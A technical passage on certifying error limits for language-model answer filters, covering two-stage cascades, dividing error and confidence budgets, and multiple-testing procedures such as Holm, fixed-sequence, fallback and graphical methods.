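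In general, the wrong outputs that pass both rules cannot outnumber those that pass the first. If the first rule accepts a share a₁ of all outputs with error at most ε₁, and both rules together accept a share a₁₂, the combined error is therefore at most

ε₁ · a₁ / a₁₂.

In the example this is 5% × 100/20, or 25%. If the two rules accepted none of the same correct outputs, every output that passed both would be wrong. Good scores tend to be high on the same correct outputs, so requiring both usually lowers the error in practice, but the two separate certificates do not guarantee this.

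For the "either" rule, separate certificates do give a bound. Let W be the event that an output is wrong, and let A₁ and A₂ be the events that the first and second rules accept it. Then

P(W | A₁ or A₂) ≤ [P(W and A₁) + P(W and A₂)] / P(A₁ or A₂) ≤ P(W | A₁) + P(W | A₂) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

The first step is the union bound. The second holds because P(A₁ or A₂) is at least as large as each of P(A₁) and P(A₂), so replacing the shared denominator with these probabilities cannot lower the total.

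The combined error rate can come close to this sum. If the two rules accept the same 95 correct outputs but each accepts 5 different incorrect ones, accepting every output that passes either rule releases 105 outputs with 10 errors, or 9.5%. When both rules have the same limit ε, the worst possible combined error rate is 2ε/(1 + ε), which is also 9.5% for a 5% limit. Guaranteeing 5% overall from separate certificates would require each rule to meet a limit of about 2.6%.

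Dividing the tolerated error this way makes the test much stricter. Suppose each rule accepts 200 calibration outputs and 250 outputs pass at least one rule. With δ at 10%, each rule can make at most one error to meet its 2.6% limit, while a direct test of the combined rule against a 5% limit allows seven errors among the 250.

### The two-step rule

Let the first step accept a share a₁ of all outputs with error rate r₁. Let the second step accept a further share a₂, taken from what the first rejected, with error rate r₂. The selective error of the whole rule is

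(a₁r₁ + a₂r₂) / (a₁ + a₂).

This is a weighted average of r₁ and r₂, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. If each step meets the limit ε on the outputs it accepts, the whole rule does too, so the designer does not have to divide ε. In the table of nine cells, the first step can accept the 380 outputs with a high first score, at an error rate of 2.9%. The second step then accepts 180 of the rest with 9 errors, a rate of exactly 5%, and the combined error rate is 3.6%.

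The designer must measure r₂ on outputs that the first step rejects. In the example with 10 errors in 105, the second rule has an error rate of 5% when applied to all outputs. But after the first rule accepts its 100 outputs, the second accepts only five more, and all five are wrong. A certificate for the second score on the full stream of outputs therefore does not limit the error rate in the second step.

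The first threshold decides which outputs reach the second step. If the designer picks it by looking at the calibration labels, those labels influence which outputs are used to test the second threshold, and the error count no longer follows the binomial distribution. The designer can avoid this by fixing the first threshold on separate labelled data, or by treating every pair of thresholds as a candidate with its own share of δ. Twenty values for each threshold make 400 candidates.

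Certifying the steps separately also requires enough data in each. If the designer gives half of a 10% δ to each step, the second step needs at least 59 accepted calibration outputs to meet a 5% limit, even with no errors among them. A single test of the whole rule avoids this requirement and lets a good first step compensate for a weaker second one. In the nine-cell table, the two steps release 560 outputs with 20 errors, and a 5% limit on the total would allow 28.

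### A joint limit for two models

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, calibrate both thresholds of a two-step system together. One language model answers each question. If its uncertainty is too high, a second model answers instead, and if that model is also too uncertain, the user gets no answer. For each pair of thresholds, the method counts the accepted answers n and the errors k on the calibration set. It keeps the pairs for which

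k + 1 ≤ εn

and chooses the one that accepts the most. With 200 accepted answers and a 5% limit, this allows nine errors, compared with five under the binomial bound at a δ of 10%.

One test used commonsense multiple-choice questions, with Qwen2.5-3B as the first model and LLaMA-3.1-8B as the second, both from 2024. At a 5% limit, the first model alone accepted 20.3% of questions, the second alone 33.4%, and the two-step system 33.9%. The system gained only half a percentage point over the better model, but the smaller model reduced computation by handling about half of the accepted questions. With the stronger Qwen2.5-7B as the first model, acceptance rose from 50.7% to 51.0%.

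Wang, Aniri and colleagues also tried calibrating each model's threshold separately at the same limit, and found that the whole system lost its guarantee. This fits the argument about r₂, since a threshold calibrated on all questions may not suit the ones the first model passes on.

The joint method has no δ. Its theorem states that an accepted answer is wrong with probability at most ε, averaged over possible calibration sets. This is false if both models are wrong on 6% of questions whatever their scores and ε is 5%. Some calibration sets will by luck contain a pair of thresholds that accepts 20 answers with no errors, which is enough to pass. Whenever the system releases answers, 6% of them are wrong, so the average over calibration sets is also 6%. The average error stayed within the limit in the experiments, but a designer who needs a guarantee can run the same joint search with the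 binomial bound and count every pair of thresholds as a candidate.

### When the error counts over all questions

A two-step rule can apply the full error limit at each step because selective error is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If, out of 1,000 questions, the first step accepts 400 answers with 12 errors and the second accepts 200 with 10 errors, the combined selective error is 22/600, or 3.7%, which lies between the steps' own rates of 3% and 5%. Some systems instead limit the share of all questions that receive an accepted wrong answer. By that measure, the two steps' error rates are 1.2% and 1.0%, which add up to 2.2%, so a designer who checks each step separately has to divide the limit between them.

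In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the tolerated error among three language models of increasing size. They try several formulas for dividing it, based on each model's cost, the share of questions that reach it and its error rate. They then use separate data to choose one of the resulting systems, and test on fresh questions whether each stage's error stays within its share. If any stage fails, the system is not deployed.

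Dividing the limit among stages can waste part of it. In one failure on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the total limit was 25%, and the three stages received 14.6%, 7.3% and 3.07%. Their estimated errors, with a small correction for sample size, were 9.7%, 5.3% and 3.12%. The total was only 18.2%, but the whole system failed because the third stage exceeded its share. That stage would have passed with one fewer error on the 384 questions used to check it.

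Checking each stage separately lets the designer see which stage to fix. The divided system also passed at a limit of 35% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, while a comparison system with an undivided limit passed only at 45% or higher. The two methods chose their thresholds differently, so this result does not isolate the effect of dividing the limit. For users, the thresholds mattered more than the certificate. At a limit of 45%, running the middle model alone was cheaper and more accurate than the certified three-model system on all three sets of questions.

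The guarantee of Sun and colleagues is also an average over calibration sets, but it does not fail as the LEC theorem does. When calibration fails, the system accepts no answers and so adds no errors to an average over all questions, whereas selective error leaves those cases out of the average. The guarantee has a different gap, because when no stage accepts an answer, the system still returns the one with the highest confidence, and errors in these answers do not count toward the limit. In the tests at 45%, this happened for 3 of 300 GSM8K questions and for none in the other two sets.

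### Outputs that can fail in several ways

An answer can be harmful without being false, for example by giving accurate instructions for something dangerous. The designer might tolerate false answers in 5% of released outputs but harmful ones in only 1%. A rule then has to meet both limits.

For each limit, the designer computes a p-value, which is the probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit. The rule is certified when the largest p-value is at most δ. If the rule breaks a limit, say the one on harmful answers, it can be certified only if the p-value for that limit is at most δ, which happens with probability at most δ. Requiring the other test to pass as well can only make a false certificate less likely. This bound holds however the two kinds of failure are related, and δ does not have to be divided between the tests.

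Suppose a rule accepts 400 calibration outputs, of which 12 are false and one is harmful. The p-value is 3.6% for false answers and 9.0% for harmful ones. Both are below a δ of 10%, so the rule passes both limits. If the designer had halved δ and tested each limit at 5%, the single harmful answer would have made the rule fail.

However, a good rule can now fail either of two tests. A test's power is the probability that it passes a rule that truly meets its limit. If two independent tests each have a power of 80%, a good rule passes both only 64% of the time. With five such tests, it passes all of them only 33% of the time. The tests usually use the same outputs, so they may not be independent, but the probability of passing two tests with 80% power each is always between 60% and 80%. For an 80% chance of passing two independent tests, each needs a power of about 89%, which requires more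 labelled outputs or a rule that is further below its limits.

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to several limits in this way. In one application, a program that detects objects in images must meet separate limits on how many objects it misses and how poorly its outlines match the true ones, among other measures. *MultiRisk* (2025) instead gives each kind of failure its own filter, with a separate threshold and limit, and applies the filters in a fixed order.

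Sometimes the user sets a single limit, ε, on outputs that fail in any way. By the union bound, separate tests for the two kinds of failure guarantee that limit if their individual limits add up to ε. For example, a 5% limit could be split into 4% for false answers and 1% for harmful ones.

Dividing ε can make a rule fail that would otherwise pass. In the same 400 outputs, with 12 false answers and a limit of 4%, the p-value is 18.8%, so the rule fails. But if reviewers have checked every output for both kinds of failure, the designer can count the outputs with at least one failure. There are at most 13, which gives a p-value of at most 6.1% at a 5% limit, so the rule passes. Dividing ε is only necessary when no such joint count exists, for example because different reviewers labelled different outputs or because engineers calibrated each part of the system separately.

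### Dividing the limit between retrieval and answering

In retrieval-augmented question answering, a common two-part system, a retriever searches documents for relevant passages and a language model answers the question from what the retriever finds. The system can fail because the retriever misses the relevant passage or the model draws a wrong answer from it.

*TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) divides an error allowance between these two parts. It returns a set of possible answers to each question, and an error means the set contains no correct answer. This differs from selective error because the system answers every question and returns a larger set when uncertainty is higher. The division works the same way as for any failure that can arise in two places.

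The method allows the retriever an error rate of α₁ and the language model an error rate of α₂. It chooses a similarity cut-off for the retriever so that the retrieved passages include the relevant one for at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of questions. It then samples 30 answers from the language model for each question and passage, groups those with the same meaning, and keeps the groups that occur often enough. It chooses the frequency cut-off so that the kept groups include a correct answer for at least a fraction 1 − α₂ of questions when the model has the relevant passage. The final set combines the answers from all retrieved passages. It can lack a correct answer only if the retriever or the language model has failed, so by the union bound this happens for at most a fraction α₁ + α₂ of questions.

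A designer with a total error allowance of 10% could divide it between the retriever and the language model as 5% and 5%, or as 2% and 8%. Both divisions give the same guarantee, but they produce answer sets of different sizes. If one more percentage point would let the retriever drop many useless passages, and losing that point would make the language model keep only a few extra answers, then moving the point to the retriever makes the final sets smaller. The best division is the one where no such move would shrink the sets further.

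TRAQ looks for this division with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses earlier results to choose what to try next. It tries different divisions on 300 questions and measures the average number of distinct answers in the final sets. It then calibrates the chosen division on another 300 questions. Because the search doesn't use the second group, it does not weaken the guarantee.

Li, Lee and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, language models that were current in 2023. When the sets had to include a correct answer for 80% or 90% of questions, they were on average 16.2% smaller with the search than without it. The gain varied a lot. With GPT-3.5 and a 90% target, the average set shrank from 10.3 to 8.9 distinct answers for biomedical questions but grew from 5.8 to 5.9 for trivia questions. At targets of 50% and 60%, the search made almost no difference with GPT-3.5.

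The final sets included a correct answer more often than the target required. The language model sometimes answers correctly without the relevant passage, and the union bound counts this as a failure. The test also left out the hardest questions, using only those for which the retriever placed the relevant passage among its first 20 results and the model could produce a correct answer from it. For the biomedical collection, the retriever met the first condition on about 76% of test questions, so the guarantee does not cover a large share of what users might ask.

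These figures are for a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets. A stronger version holds with probability 1 − δ and also divides δ equally between the two parts. With GPT-3.5 and a 90% target, the stronger version raised the average set size for biomedical questions from 8.9 to 16.3 distinct answers.

### Dividing the limit between sampling and filtering

*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) also returns sets of answers, but it divides the tolerated error between generating answers and removing bad ones. The first stage sets the number of answers sampled per question to the smallest number for which the binomial upper bound on the share of questions without any correct sample is at most α. If the largest permitted number of samples is not enough, the system declines to answer at that α.

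The second stage removes answers whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The designer calibrates this threshold only on questions that have a correct answer among their samples, and allows the filter to remove every correct answer for at most a share β of them. A question that has already failed in the first stage cannot fail again in the second, so the total is at most

α + (1 − α)β = α + β − αβ.

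For an α of 5% and a β of 10%, this gives 14.5%, while adding the two gives 15%. The difference is small because few questions fail in the first stage.

With these two allowances, the final sets from five language models lacked a correct answer for 12.5% to 13.8% of trivia questions, below the 14.5% limit. With a β of 10%, the filter reduced the average set for LLaMA-3.1-8B from 7.9 answers to 5.5.

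Wang, Fan and Wang's claim that the total limit holds with probability 1 − δ over calibration sets is too strong. The binomial bound gives the first stage such a guarantee, but the filter's method controls its error only on average. A particular calibration set can therefore produce a filter whose error exceeds β, and δ does not limit how often this happens. A binomial bound for the filter, computed on separate calibration questions and using part of δ, would support their claim.

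### Calibrating a second stage after selection

SAFER also uses the same calibration questions to choose the number of samples and to set the filter. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) explains why this reuse is a problem. Average guarantees depend on exchangeability, which means a new example could swap places with any calibration example without changing the probabilities. If the first stage depends on the calibration examples but not on the new one, the calibration examples that pass it are no longer exchangeable with the new one.

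Their own system classifies images in two stages. The first withholds low-confidence images, using a threshold meant to accept at least a chosen share of all images. The second gives each accepted image a set of possible labels and limits how often that set misses the true label. In a two-step acceptance rule, by contrast, the second stage works on what the first rejects. In both cases, the second stage has to be calibrated on the outputs that will reach it.

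Xu and colleagues offer two solutions. One recomputes the first threshold for every new image, including that image in the calculation, which restores exchangeability but takes more computing. The other computes both thresholds once and adds safety margins, so the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. This second method splits δ equally between the estimates of the acceptance rate and the errors. The margin for errors grows with the number of threshold pairs because the proof applies the union bound to all of them.

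These margins can take up much of the limit. In one experiment, the system was meant to accept 70% of images and miss the true label for at most 10% of those, so misses could make up 7% of all images. With 10,000 calibration images and a δ of 10%, the formula gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points for a single pair of thresholds and 2.5 points with 100 values for each threshold.

The published results do not match this formula. Even with a single pair of thresholds, the margins should have kept the error on accepted images at about 7.9% or lower. Xu and colleagues report 9.6%, so the experiment seems to have used smaller margins than the proof requires.

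The paper also describes a search for the value of the first threshold that gives the smallest label sets, but notes that its main theorem does not cover the value the search finds. In the version with safety margins, the search would be safe with the full margins, because those hold for every pair of thresholds at once.

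## Dividing the confidence budget among scores and thresholds

After choosing the form of a rule, the designer chooses its thresholds, usually by looking at how each candidate performs on the calibration set. The confidence budget δ has to cover the whole search, because any candidate could pass by luck. How strict each test must be depends on how many candidates there are and how the designer divides δ among them.

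### Counting the candidates

Suppose a designer has two scores and tries 50 thresholds on each. Fifty rules use only the first score, 50 use only the second, and 50 × 50 = 2,500 require both scores to pass, for a total of 2,600 candidates. Rules that accept an output when either score passes would add 2,500 more. A weighted sum with ten weightings and 50 thresholds for each would add 500.

The designer will deploy only one rule, but every candidate counts, including the discarded ones. For example, a designer might try 50 thresholds on a third score, see that none pass, and drop the score. With a different calibration set, one of those thresholds could have passed by luck, and the designer might then have deployed it. The same goes for any prompt, model version or definition of an error that the designer compares using the calibration labels.

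Choices that don't depend on the calibration set use none of the confidence budget. If the designer uses other labelled outputs to fit the weights for summing the scores and to narrow 50 thresholds down to ten, the budget has to cover only those ten.

### The Learn then Test framework

Learn then Test, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, treats the search as a set of hypothesis tests. Call a candidate bad if its selective error is above the limit ε, and good otherwise. The method has three steps:

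1. List the candidates. For each one, the hypothesis to test is that the candidate is bad.
2. Compute each candidate's p-value from the calibration set, which is the chance of so few errors at an error rate of exactly ε. For a bad candidate, the chance of a p-value at or below any level u is at most u.
3. Apply a testing procedure that decides which candidates to certify, and for which the chance of certifying even one bad candidate is at most δ. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate.

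As with thresholds on a single score, the designer can then deploy whichever certified rule accepts the most calibration outputs.

A weaker guarantee would not allow this free choice. Some procedures control the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad rules among those certified. *False Discovery Rate Control in Ordered Sequential Testing* (2026) develops such procedures for tests in a preset order. If a procedure certifies 20 rules and one is bad, only 5% are bad, but the designer may still deploy that one. Loose thresholds accept more outputs and usually lead to more errors, so the rule with the highest acceptance rate is one of the likelier ones to be bad.

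The documentation of MAPIE, an open-source Python library, includes an example of the framework, *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*. A simulated judge scores answers for hallucination, flags those above an upper threshold, clears those below a lower one, and abstains in between. Each threshold has five possible values, leaving at most 19 pairs after the program removes those in the wrong order. With δ at 10%, the program certified three pairs and chose the one that abstained least. On test data, this pair abstained on 7.7% of answers, and 88.0% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations, compared with a target of 80%. A naive search, which only required the observed calibration figures to meet the targets, chose a pair that never abstained, and 81.6% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations. Since the naive pair also met the target, certification led to more abstention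 in this example but did not prevent a failure.

### Equal and unequal shares

The simplest testing procedure is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each of K candidates an equal share of the failure budget, δ/K. With 2,600 candidates and δ at 5%, each test runs at a level of about 0.002%.

Equal shares can work well when the list is short. Wang, Ye and colleagues tested 20 thresholds at δ/20 each and compared this with their new method, whose guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. Equal shares retained more answers than the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons, the same number in three and fewer in six.

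The shares can also be unequal. Before looking at the labels, the designer gives candidate j a share w_j·δ, where the weights w_j add up to at most 1, and certifies the candidate if its p-value is no larger than its share. A bad candidate passes with probability at most w_j·δ. By the union bound, the chance that any bad candidate passes is at most

Σ w_j·δ, summed over the bad candidates,

which cannot exceed δ. The proof works for any such weights. Poor weights make good rules harder to certify, but they do not weaken the guarantee.

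Other fields have long used unequal shares. *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (Roeder and Wasserman, 2009) reviews their use in genetics, where one study can test around a million genetic markers for a link to a disease. Drug trials use them for endpoints, the outcomes by which a trial judges a drug. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022), gives an example with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for four endpoints.

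### Holm's step-down rule

The union bound only needs to cover bad candidates, but fixed shares also assign part of the budget to good ones. Holm's rule, from 1979, recovers some of that part. The designer sorts the p-values and checks whether the smallest is at most δ/K. If it is, the next smallest must be at most δ/(K − 1), the one after that at most δ/(K − 2), and so on. Testing stops at the first failure.

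To see why this is valid, let m be the number of bad candidates. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every bad candidate has a p-value above δ/m. When this holds, consider the first bad candidate that the designer reaches. All the candidates certified before it are good, so there are at most K − m of them. At least m candidates therefore remain, so the current level is at most δ/m, and the bad candidate fails.

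Holm's rule certifies every candidate that equal shares would certify, and sometimes more. But its first comparison uses the same level as equal shares, so it certifies nothing when equal shares certify nothing. The gain also shrinks as the list grows. With 2,600 candidates, the second level is δ/2,599, barely above the first level of δ/2,600.

The FDA also describes Hochberg's rule, which uses the same levels as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value. With δ at 0.05 and p-values of 0.03 and 0.045, Hochberg's rule certifies both candidates and Holm's certifies neither. However, Hochberg's guarantee can fail when some of the correlations between tests are negative, while Holm's holds under any correlation.

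### Fixed-sequence testing

Fixed-sequence testing checks the candidates in a preset order, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The designer can certify a bad candidate only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The probability of certifying any bad candidate is therefore at most δ, and the proof does not need the union bound.

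The argument no longer holds if testing continues at the full δ after a candidate fails, because a later bad candidate then gets its own chance to pass by luck.

For thresholds on one score, the natural order runs from strict to loose. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* tests 200 thresholds in this order, each at the full δ. The chance of certifying a bad threshold is at most δ even if the error rate does not rise steadily as the threshold loosens. If the error rate rises and then falls, however, testing may stop early and miss a good threshold.

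The main danger is an early failure. In an FDA example, the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001. The second result doesn't count, despite its low p-value, because testing stopped after the first.

A test early in the sequence can fail because a strict threshold accepts too few outputs. If the first threshold accepts 20 calibration outputs and all are right, the p-value at a 5% limit is 0.95^20, or 0.36, so the sequence ends before it reaches any useful threshold. In an ImageNet experiment with a 15% limit, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. At that limit, 25 correct outputs give a p-value of 0.017, but at a 5% limit they give 0.28, so the minimum would have to be higher. A designer can use separate unlabelled outputs to estimate how many each threshold will accept, and start the sequence at one that accepts enough.

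The designer can also choose L starting points and run a fixed sequence from each one at level δ/L. Each sequence certifies a bad candidate with probability at most δ/L, so by the union bound, the probability that any of them does is at most δ. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of when language models should decline to answer, uses this method to avoid depending on thresholds that accept few outputs. It uses sequences because equal shares can be too strict when neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same outputs.

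The gain varies. Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated 1,000 thresholds with 5,000 calibration examples. At a 10% limit, neither equal shares nor fixed-sequence testing certified any threshold. At 15%, only fixed-sequence testing did, and at 20% both reached the same threshold. In one test on labelling objects in photographs, the median number of labels returned rose only from five to six, and several higher percentiles did not change, though they describe the improvement in their experiments as large.

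*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) compares the methods on rules for releasing language-model answers. At its main error target, equal shares certified no rule in any of 300 trial calibrations. Two orders based on estimated prices, fitted on problems outside the calibration set, certified a rule in 23 and 22 of the trials. Even with these orders, more than 90% of trials ended without a certified rule.

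### The fallback rule

The fallback rule keeps the preset order but continues testing after a failure. The designer divides δ among the candidates before testing and tests the first at its share. Whenever a candidate passes, the designer adds the level used for that test to the next candidate's share. If a candidate fails, the designer tests the next one at its own share.

Suppose the rule certifies at least one bad candidate, and look at the first one in the order. Its level is its own share plus the shares of any unbroken run of certified candidates just before it. Those candidates are all good, so the run cannot reach the previous bad candidate, and the level is at most the candidate's own share plus the shares of the good candidates between it and the previous bad one. These maximum levels do not depend on the data. No share counts toward two of them, so they add up to at most δ, and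 by the union bound the rule certifies a bad candidate with probability at most δ.

A candidate's level under the fallback rule is never lower than its own share, so the rule certifies every candidate that would pass if each were tested at its own share alone. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) proves this even for an infinite sequence of tests. Fixed-sequence testing is the special case of the fallback rule in which the first candidate starts with the whole budget and the others start with none.

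### Two cases worked through

Suppose a designer has one threshold on each of two scores, and δ is 0.05. Score 1 gets 0.04 and score 2 gets 0.01 under both unequal shares and the fallback procedure. The fixed-sequence and fallback procedures test score 1 first. The table lists the scores each procedure certifies.

| Procedure | Starting levels | p-values 0.03 and 0.015 | p-values 0.06 and 0.004 |
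|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.025 and 0.025 | score 2 | score 2 |
| Unequal shares | 0.04 and 0.01 | score 1 | score 2 |
| Holm | 0.025 and 0.025 | both | score 2 |
| Fixed sequence | 0.05 and 0 | both | neither |
| Fallback | 0.04 and 0.01 | both | score 2 |

In the first case, score 1 has a p-value of 0.03, about what 68 accepted outputs with no errors give at a 5% limit, and score 2 has a p-value of 0.015. Equal shares of 0.025 certify only score 2, while unequal shares of 0.04 and 0.01 certify only score 1. Holm's rule certifies score 2 at 0.025, then score 1 at the full 0.05. Fixed-sequence testing certifies both at 0.05. The fallback rule certifies score 1 at 0.04, which raises the level for score 2 from 0.01 to 0.05, so score 2 also passes.

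In the second case, score 1 fails at every level in the table. Fixed-sequence testing stops there and never tests score 2, even though its p-value is 0.004. The other procedures all test score 2 at a level of at least 0.01, so it passes.

The designer has to choose the procedure before seeing these p-values, because running all five and keeping the most favourable result would be another uncorrected search.

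### Graphs as the general form

Equal and unequal shares, Holm's rule, fixed-sequence testing and the fallback rule are all special cases of a method that Bretz, Posch and colleagues (2011), in *Graphical approaches for multiple comparison procedures*, describe for clinical trials. The designer draws each candidate as a point with a starting level, and the starting levels add up to δ. An arrow from candidate i to candidate j carries a fraction g_ij, and the fractions on the arrows leaving a point add up to at most 1. When candidate i passes, the designer removes it and divides its level among the remaining candidates according to these fractions:

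new level of j = level of j + g_ij · (level of i).

The arrows that led to i must now lead to wherever i pointed. The new fraction from k to j is

(g_kj + g_ki·g_ij) / (1 − g_ki·g_ik),

where the denominator accounts for budget that would otherwise circle between k and i. Testing continues until no remaining candidate passes. If several candidates could pass at the same time, the order in which the designer removes them does not affect the final result.

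For example, suppose each of two scores has a strict and a loose threshold, and δ is 0.05. The two strict thresholds start with 0.025 each. An arrow leads from each strict threshold to the loose one on the same score, and from each loose threshold to the strict one on the other score. When a threshold passes, its whole budget moves along its arrow. Suppose the p-values are 0.01 (strict) and 0.02 (loose) for score 1, and 0.04 (strict) and 0.2 (loose) for score 2. Score 1's strict threshold passes at 0.025, and so does its loose one. That 0.025 then moves to score 2's strict threshold, which already has 0.025 and so passes at 0.05. Score 2's loose threshold fails. The graph certifies three of the four candidates, while equal shares and Holm's rule each certify only score 1's strict threshold.

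A single proof, from Goeman and Solari's *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2010), covers all these procedures. If a procedure has certified all the good candidates and none of the bad ones, the levels of the remaining candidates add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ none of them passes. With fewer certified candidates the levels are no higher, so the same bad candidates would also have failed at any earlier point. The proof requires that certifying more candidates never lowers the level of a remaining one. This must hold for any two sets of certified candidates where one contains the other, not only for the sets that come up during a particular run.

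Angelopoulos and colleagues used a graph to divide the failure budget δ among tests of about a million pairs of thresholds. Their system first decides whether an image is unfamiliar, and if not, returns a set of possible labels. One limit applied to familiar images that the system wrongly rejected, and another to label sets that missed the true label. They divided δ equally among the values of the first threshold. For each value, they tested the safest setting of the second threshold first and then moved toward riskier ones. The graph also linked each value of the first threshold to the next. With 8,000 calibration images and δ at 10%, the system broke a limit in 10% of random data splits, so the procedure used the whole budget. Equal shares for so many correlated tests would have left some of it unused. They also tried a graph that starts with the whole budget at the safest pair and spreads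 it outward, but other approaches certified more in this experiment.

### Setting the shares

The designer must set the shares, the order and any arrows without using the calibration labels. Giving the whole budget to whichever candidate has the smallest p-value would be the same as not correcting. The FDA asks drug companies to fix the weights when they design a trial, based on each endpoint's clinical importance, its likelihood of success or other factors. The designer of a system with several scores can base these choices on a pilot set of labelled outputs, results from an earlier version of the system, or published results on similar systems.

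The designer should usually give more of the budget to the score they expect to pass, but with only two scores they need to be fairly sure which one that is. Suppose only one of them can pass, and its test has a 50% chance of passing with a budget share of 0.025. Assuming a normally distributed test statistic, that chance rises to 58% at 0.04 and falls to 36% at 0.01. Moving from equal shares to 0.04 and 0.01 therefore gains 8 percentage points if the designer favors the right score and loses 14 if they favor the wrong one. The move improves the overall chance of passing only if the designer's probability of picking the right score is above about 63%.

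Roeder and Wasserman show that when the list of candidates is long, giving large weights to a few of them gains a lot of power if the guess is right and loses little if it is wrong, because each of the other candidates gives up only a small part of its share. For example, suppose there are 1,000 candidates and a total budget of 5%, and ten candidates each get 50 times the share of each other candidate. A good candidate that has a 50% chance of passing under equal shares then has an 83% chance if it is among the favoured ten and a 46% chance if it is not.

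The value of each rule matters as well as its chance of passing. In *Gain-function optimisation of graphical multiple testing procedures for confirmatory clinical trials*, Spiers, Grayling and colleagues (2026) assign a value to each possible set of successful tests, then search for the graph with the highest expected value. Every graph they search controls the family-wise error rate, so the guarantee holds even if their assumptions about the drug are wrong. They note that many companies default to testing in a fixed sequence because it is simple, and may then lose a valuable claim because an earlier test failed.

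In selective prediction, the value is the acceptance rate of the best certified rule. Suppose rule A would accept 60% of outputs and has a 52% chance of passing its test at level 0.025. Rule B would accept only 40% but has a 98% chance of passing at the same level. The table gives the expected acceptance rate, counted as zero when neither rule passes, for independent tests with normal test statistics and δ at 0.05. The last column gives this rate if the designer was wrong about B and it never passes.

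| Procedure | Expected acceptance rate | If B never passes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 49.9% | 31.0% |
| Unequal shares: A 0.04, B 0.01 | 51.2% | 35.9% |
| Holm | 52.3% | 31.0% |
| Fixed sequence, A first | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| Fixed sequence, B first | 52.3% | 0% |
| Fallback, B first: B 0.04, A 0.01 | 52.4% | 22.3% |

If the shares are fixed, A should get the larger one, because B will probably pass anyway. Roeder and Wasserman's formula for the weights that certify the most good candidates on average gives about 0.041 to A and 0.009 to B. If the procedure transfers budget after a pass, B should be tested first, because it will probably pass and A then gets the full 0.05. Holm's rule doesn't need an order and does almost as well here as the best procedure. If B never passes, Holm's rule loses less than the sequences that start with B. It is a good default for two or three candidates.

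When there are many thresholds, the designer should divide δ first among the scores and then among the thresholds on each score. Suppose δ is 0.05, one score has 200 thresholds and the other has ten. Equal shares over all 210 thresholds would give the first score 95% of the budget only because the designer searched it more finely. If each score gets half the budget instead, each threshold on the second score gets 0.0025 rather than 0.00024, about ten times as much. Each threshold on the first score gets 0.000125, about half its share under the equal split.

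Fixed sequences can then avoid most of the reduction in test levels that a fine search causes. For the 2,600 candidates at the start, the designer could give 0.02 to rules on the first score, 0.01 to rules on the second, and 0.02 to the pairs. One fixed sequence tests the 50 thresholds on the first score from strict to loose, each at 0.02, and another tests those on the second at 0.01. The pairs form 50 sequences, one for each threshold on the first score, and each sequence runs at 0.0004. These levels add up to 0.05, so the union bound covers the whole search. Equal shares would have given each candidate a level of 0.00002, so even the pairs now have a level about 20 times higher. The pairs benefit only if their sequences get past the first few thresholds, so each sequence should start at a threshold that accepts enough outputs.

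A designer who has no good reason to test the thresholds in a particular order can use part of the labelled data to choose one. Angelopoulos and colleagues use one part to choose a path through the possible thresholds and the other to run fixed-sequence testing along it, and *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) builds on the same idea. The labels used to choose the path cannot be reused in the tests, so the tests have fewer labelled outputs.

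## What the division costs in data and accepted outputs

To pass a test at only a share of δ, the designer needs more labelled outputs or a threshold that accepts fewer outputs. The number of labels needed rises quickly over the first few candidates and then more slowly, so 100 candidates need about three times as many labels as one. The loss in accepted outputs is less predictable, and with few labels, adding a second score can reduce the number of outputs accepted overall.

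### Why the cost grows slowly

Let the margin m be the gap between the error limit ε and the highest observed error rate that passes the binomial test. With 1,000 accepted outputs and both ε and δ at 5%, a rule passes if it has at most 38 errors, so the margin is 1.2 percentage points.

A rule whose true error is exactly ε passes only if its observed rate falls at least m below ε. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for binomial counts, says that among n accepted outputs the chance of this is at most

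exp(−n·m² / (2ε)).

With K candidates at equal shares, this chance may be at most δ/K. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

m = √(2ε · ln(K/δ) / n).

The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates, which appears inside a logarithm under a square root. With δ at 5%, going from one candidate to two multiplies the margin by √(ln 40 / ln 20), or 1.11. Going from one to 2,600 multiplies it by 1.90.

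In the formula, n is proportional to ln(K/δ) for a fixed margin. Each extra batch of outputs multiplies the chance of a false pass by the same factor, so halving that chance takes the same number of extra outputs whether it starts at 5% or 0.005%.

The Chernoff bound is looser than the binomial test, so the formula overstates the margin and understates how fast it grows as candidates are added. With 1,000 accepted outputs, the binomial test allows 38 errors for one candidate, 36 for each of two and 23 for each of 2,600. The margin grows by a factor of 1.17 from one candidate to two and 2.25 from one to 2,600, compared with 1.11 and 1.90 in the formula.

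### How many labels a test needs

The smallest calibration set that can certify a rule is one in which every accepted output is right. The test then requires (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ/K, or

n ≥ ln(K/δ) / −ln(1 − ε).

The table gives this minimum when ε and δ are both 5%. The last column gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of passing, relative to the size needed for a single candidate.

| Candidates | Level of each test | Error-free outputs needed | Errors allowed in 1,000 | Relative sample for 80% power |
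|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 38 | 1 |
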